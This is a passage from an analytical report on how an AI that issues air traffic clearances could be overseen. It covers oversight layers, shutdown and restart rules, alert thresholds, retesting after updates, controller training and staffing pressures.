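At Prestwick, controllers worked the traffic, supervisors limited it and managers studied the ratings. Gaube and colleagues propose a general framework with a similar division into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system, and compliance oversight enforces the rules. One of their examples is air traffic control tools that predict conflicts and recommend solutions. The table extends this example to an AI that prepares or issues clearances.

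| Layer | Who | Logs and reports they use | What they decide | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Controller and shift supervisor | The traffic display, AI proposals and alerts; the system logs every action | Accept, change or reject a clearance; take back a flight; switch the AI off | Continuously |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers at the provider and supplier | Pooled logs of accepted and rejected clearances, incident reports, replays | Narrow the operational domain, change the training, redesign or retrain the AI | Weekly or monthly, and after any serious incident |
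| Compliance | The provider's audit and safety assurance staff, who report to the national authority | Audits, investigations, measured catch rates | Demand evidence, suspend use, allow a restart | On a schedule, and after any serious incident or change |

The layers are necessary because a single controller sees too few cases to notice a pattern. Suppose the AI misjudges a heavy jet's climb badly enough to need a correction once in every 40 of a controller's shifts. Someone who works four shifts a week sees the problem every ten weeks and may dismiss it. A centre with 300 such controllers would see 30 cases a week. If the logs show that most of them involve heavy jets on warm afternoons, the provider can bar the AI from giving those jets direct climbs while developers correct the forecast. Compliance staff then check that the restriction works and that the catch rate in the safety argument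 still holds.

Finding out why a prediction was wrong depends on what the system records. Gaube and colleagues recommend logging the intermediate steps of a prediction, such as the wind estimate and the assumed aircraft performance, in a form that nobody can alter. An engineer can then check whether the error came from the assumed climb rate or the wind estimate. A log of only the clearance and the controller's click would not show which was wrong.

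They also warn that real-time oversight can fail if the controller's and supervisor's duties are unclear. The simplest remedy is to let either of them switch the AI off without asking the other. Restarting it should be harder. After a routine technical fault, the supervisor could restart the AI once engineers have confirmed the cause, but after a dangerous clearance, the decision should be made by compliance staff, who are not responsible for keeping traffic moving.

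Performance targets can undermine all three layers. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity goals that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A provider that ranked controllers by how many proposals they accepted would give them an incentive to stop checking those proposals.

On a delegated flight, the controller may have only seconds to notice an error, and oversight can then be infeasible even when every system is working normally. In the air traffic example, Gaube and colleagues write that infeasible oversight is almost unheard of in this field, apart from rare cases such as the failure of a whole system. That may be true of today's tools, because a controller turns their output into a clearance, but the claim needs qualification for delegated flights.

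### Single events and rising counts

Some events should stop the AI at once, however good its record. They include a dangerous clearance reaching a crew, an independent check going out of service, and a handover in which a controller doesn't know which flights are theirs. In each case a safeguard has failed or is missing.

Other warning signs indicate a problem only when they become more frequent, so the provider has to choose a limit in advance. Suppose controllers at one centre correct an average of two clearances a month for the same kind of error. The table shows how two possible limits would perform if corrections occur at random.

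| Step back if a month has | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of noticing in a given month that the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more corrections | 48% | 71% |
| 6 or more corrections | 18% | 55% |

The lower limit detects a real deterioration sooner but interrupts service needlessly about once every two years. That is acceptable if a step back causes little disruption. A sector with enough staff to work without the AI can return from approval mode to advice within minutes and keep all its traffic. If the provider has already let traffic grow or staff numbers fall, the same false alarm causes delays, which gives managers a reason to prefer the higher limit.

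Fewer corrections may mean that the AI has improved or that controllers have stopped checking its clearances, and the log looks the same in both cases. The provider can tell which has happened by having instructors review a random sample of accepted clearances. If the share of unsafe clearances has not fallen, the controllers' checking has become worse.

### What a model update should trigger

EASA notes that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in data quality and operating conditions. It lists configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use) as part of AI assurance. The existing rules require a new safety assessment for a retrained network but don't specify which tests to repeat. The following table lists the proposed tests.

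| What changed | Tests of the AI to repeat | Tests of the supervision to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | All of them, including a new shadow trial | Seeded-error trial with the new version's own errors |
| One written rule | Exercises that use the rule, then the full set on recorded traffic | Trials for the errors the rule affects |
| Source of wind or aircraft data | Recorded traffic, rare events and a shadow trial | Trials for slow climbs and bad data |
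| Controller's screen | None, if the AI's inputs and outputs are unchanged | All of them |
| Sector boundary or agreement with a neighbour | Recorded traffic rearranged to fit the new sector | Trials for broken agreements and handovers |

Gaube and colleagues report that most air traffic organisations often require changes to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before going live. An AI that gives one clearance a minute would give about 40,000 in four weeks of simulation at normal speed. Even if none caused an incident, testers could conclude only that fewer than about one in 13,000 is unsafe. The number and variety of situations tested therefore matter more than the number of weeks.

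Experience with the old version still provides some evidence about the new one. Suppose the old version has issued 300,000 clearances, about seven months of continuous work, and none was unsafe. The provider can then be 95% confident that the old version's rate of unsafe clearances is below one in 100,000. Suppose also that developers give the new version the same traffic situations, and it chooses a different clearance in 3% of them, or 9,000.

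The old record supports the 291,000 clearances that stayed the same, but it is not evidence about the other 9,000. If one in 1,000 of those is unsafe, the changes alone produce three unsafe clearances per 100,000, three times the limit the old record supported. Instructors can therefore concentrate on the 9,000. If they review them all and find none unsafe, the provider can be 95% confident that the changes add fewer than one unsafe clearance per 100,000.

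The old version's record is imperfect evidence even for the clearances that the new version leaves unchanged. In live use, one different clearance alters the traffic that the AI faces next, so the new version will soon meet situations outside the comparison. The controllers' experience also becomes less useful. After months with the old version, they might have learned that it misjudges heavy jets in a climb. If retraining fixes that fault but makes the AI worse at turns, they will still be checking climbs when they need to check turns.

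A new version should therefore begin at least one stage below the old one. If the old version worked in approval mode, the new one would first run in a shadow trial and then give advice for some weeks while controllers learned how it behaves. Two updates a year, each requiring four weeks of reduced traffic, would reduce traffic for 15% of the year, so a provider has good reason to combine small improvements into fewer releases. The provider should also keep the previous version ready, because returning to a system with a known record is safer than repairing a new one in a hurry.

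### Training, manual control and time on watch

Every controller should train on the AI's known failures before supervising it. For the slow climb, the exercise would mix jets that climb as predicted with jets that don't, so that controllers practise telling them apart. NATS includes a formal assessment in all controller training for an airspace change, from short briefings to series of simulations. An equivalent assessment here would require controllers to catch a set number of the AI's real errors in time. NATS's *The psychology of air traffic control* (2025) describes another useful step, in which the company demonstrated new tools in a realistic shadowing suite to build controllers' confidence. An AI demonstration should also show the tool failing, since confidence alone could make over-reliance worse.

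Controllers also need regular manual control to keep up their skills. If a controller would normally resolve 20 conflicts a shift, switching the AI off for a quarter of each shift would leave about five for practice. Controllers would also rehearse the handover every day. As long as traffic stays at or below what people can handle unaided, this doesn't reduce capacity, although some flights would lose the better climbs the AI had found.

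Controllers would still need a simulator to practice for total AI failures, storms and frozen radar data, which they can't do in quiet live traffic. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence that exposure to AI can weaken skills even where safety depends on them. A provider should therefore measure controllers' manual skill from the start rather than wait for a visible decline.

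No rule yet limits how long a controller may supervise an AI that issues clearances. A sensible limit is the longest session in which the provider has measured controllers catching an acceptable share of errors. If controllers caught 95% of planted errors in one-hour trials, the provider would have evidence only for sessions of up to an hour. It could then have controllers alternate those sessions with manual control or breaks.

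### The pressure on posts

All these measures need people, and the United States is short of controllers. In April, the FAA had about 11,000 fully certified controllers, about 1,560 (12%) fewer than the target of 12,563 it set in May (FAA, 2026). Another 4,000 people were in training, about 1,000 of them already certified at other facilities. The agency plans to hire 2,200 controllers in fiscal year 2026, 2,300 in 2027 and 2,400 in 2028, but certifying a new one can take more than two years.

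The plan would use AI to simulate and manage traffic before the day of departure, and doesn't propose replacing controllers with it. It seeks to save controllers' time through a new staffing model and automated scheduling. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, said at an FAA event that new technology would be a "force multiplier" and would not compete with his members for work, according to Michigan Public's *'We can do better,' FAA head says* (2026).

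A tool that lets controllers handle more traffic can put pressure on staffing levels without anyone losing a job. NATS reported that iFACTS raised airspace capacity by an average of 15% with no additional operational staff. At that rate, the same traffic could be handled with 13% fewer people. If a similar tool gave every US controller the same gain, 11,000 people could do the work of 12,650, which is slightly more than the FAA's target, so the shortage would disappear on paper before any new controllers had qualified.

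That calculation is too generous, because many US controllers work in airport towers, where such a tool would not help, and extra airspace capacity does not directly reduce the number of people needed. But it shows why a budget office might find the idea attractive. The loss of staff would be hard to reverse. If a fault called for taking the AI out of service the next month, replacing the missing controllers would take at least two years, and until then the provider would have to restrict traffic or keep using a system it had reason to distrust.

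A provider should therefore keep as many staff as manual operation requires through all five stages. The early stages may need more people than usual, as at Prestwick, where a second team stood by. If evidence later supports smaller teams, the provider could reduce them through retirements, no faster than it could train replacements.

### What caution costs

Supporters of faster introduction object that the present system has risks too. The FAA's plan links excessive overtime to fatigue and burnout, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in January 2026 that the hiring and certification of controllers had not kept pace with the growth in air travel. If a supervised AI would prevent some of the errors that tired controllers make, each month of further trials lets those errors continue.

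Whether this argument succeeds depends on how likely the AI is to have a serious flaw that tests have missed. Take the earlier invented figures of 15 losses of separation per million flight hours for today's controllers and 11 for the supervised AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a hidden flaw that makes the AI's figure 45. Immediate full use would then produce an expected

0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 45 = 17.8

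losses, which is worse than 15 even though the AI is probably safer. Immediate use comes out ahead only if the chance of such a flaw is below about 12%.

If overwork had raised the controllers' own figure to 25, immediate use would be the better choice as long as the chance of a serious flaw was below 41%. So the objection is strong at badly understaffed facilities. But the same tired controllers would be supervising the AI and would probably catch fewer of its mistakes, so the figure of 11 would rise too.

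Short staffing also makes the AI harder to introduce. If a centre gave each of its 300 controllers as much training as NATS gave for iFACTS, the training would take about 18,750 hours of their time. At 1,600 working hours a year, that is the full-time work of almost 12 people. A centre that already relies on overtime would have to add more overtime or restrict traffic.

Starting small limits the harm from a mistake. If the AI handles one flight in ten, the hidden flaw would add about three losses per million flight hours across the centre instead of 30. The stages can also be shorter if each ends when there is enough evidence instead of on a fixed date, and if several centres use the same version and pool their results. Meanwhile, better schedules and advice tools can give some relief to the facilities with the most tired controllers, without the AI issuing clearances.
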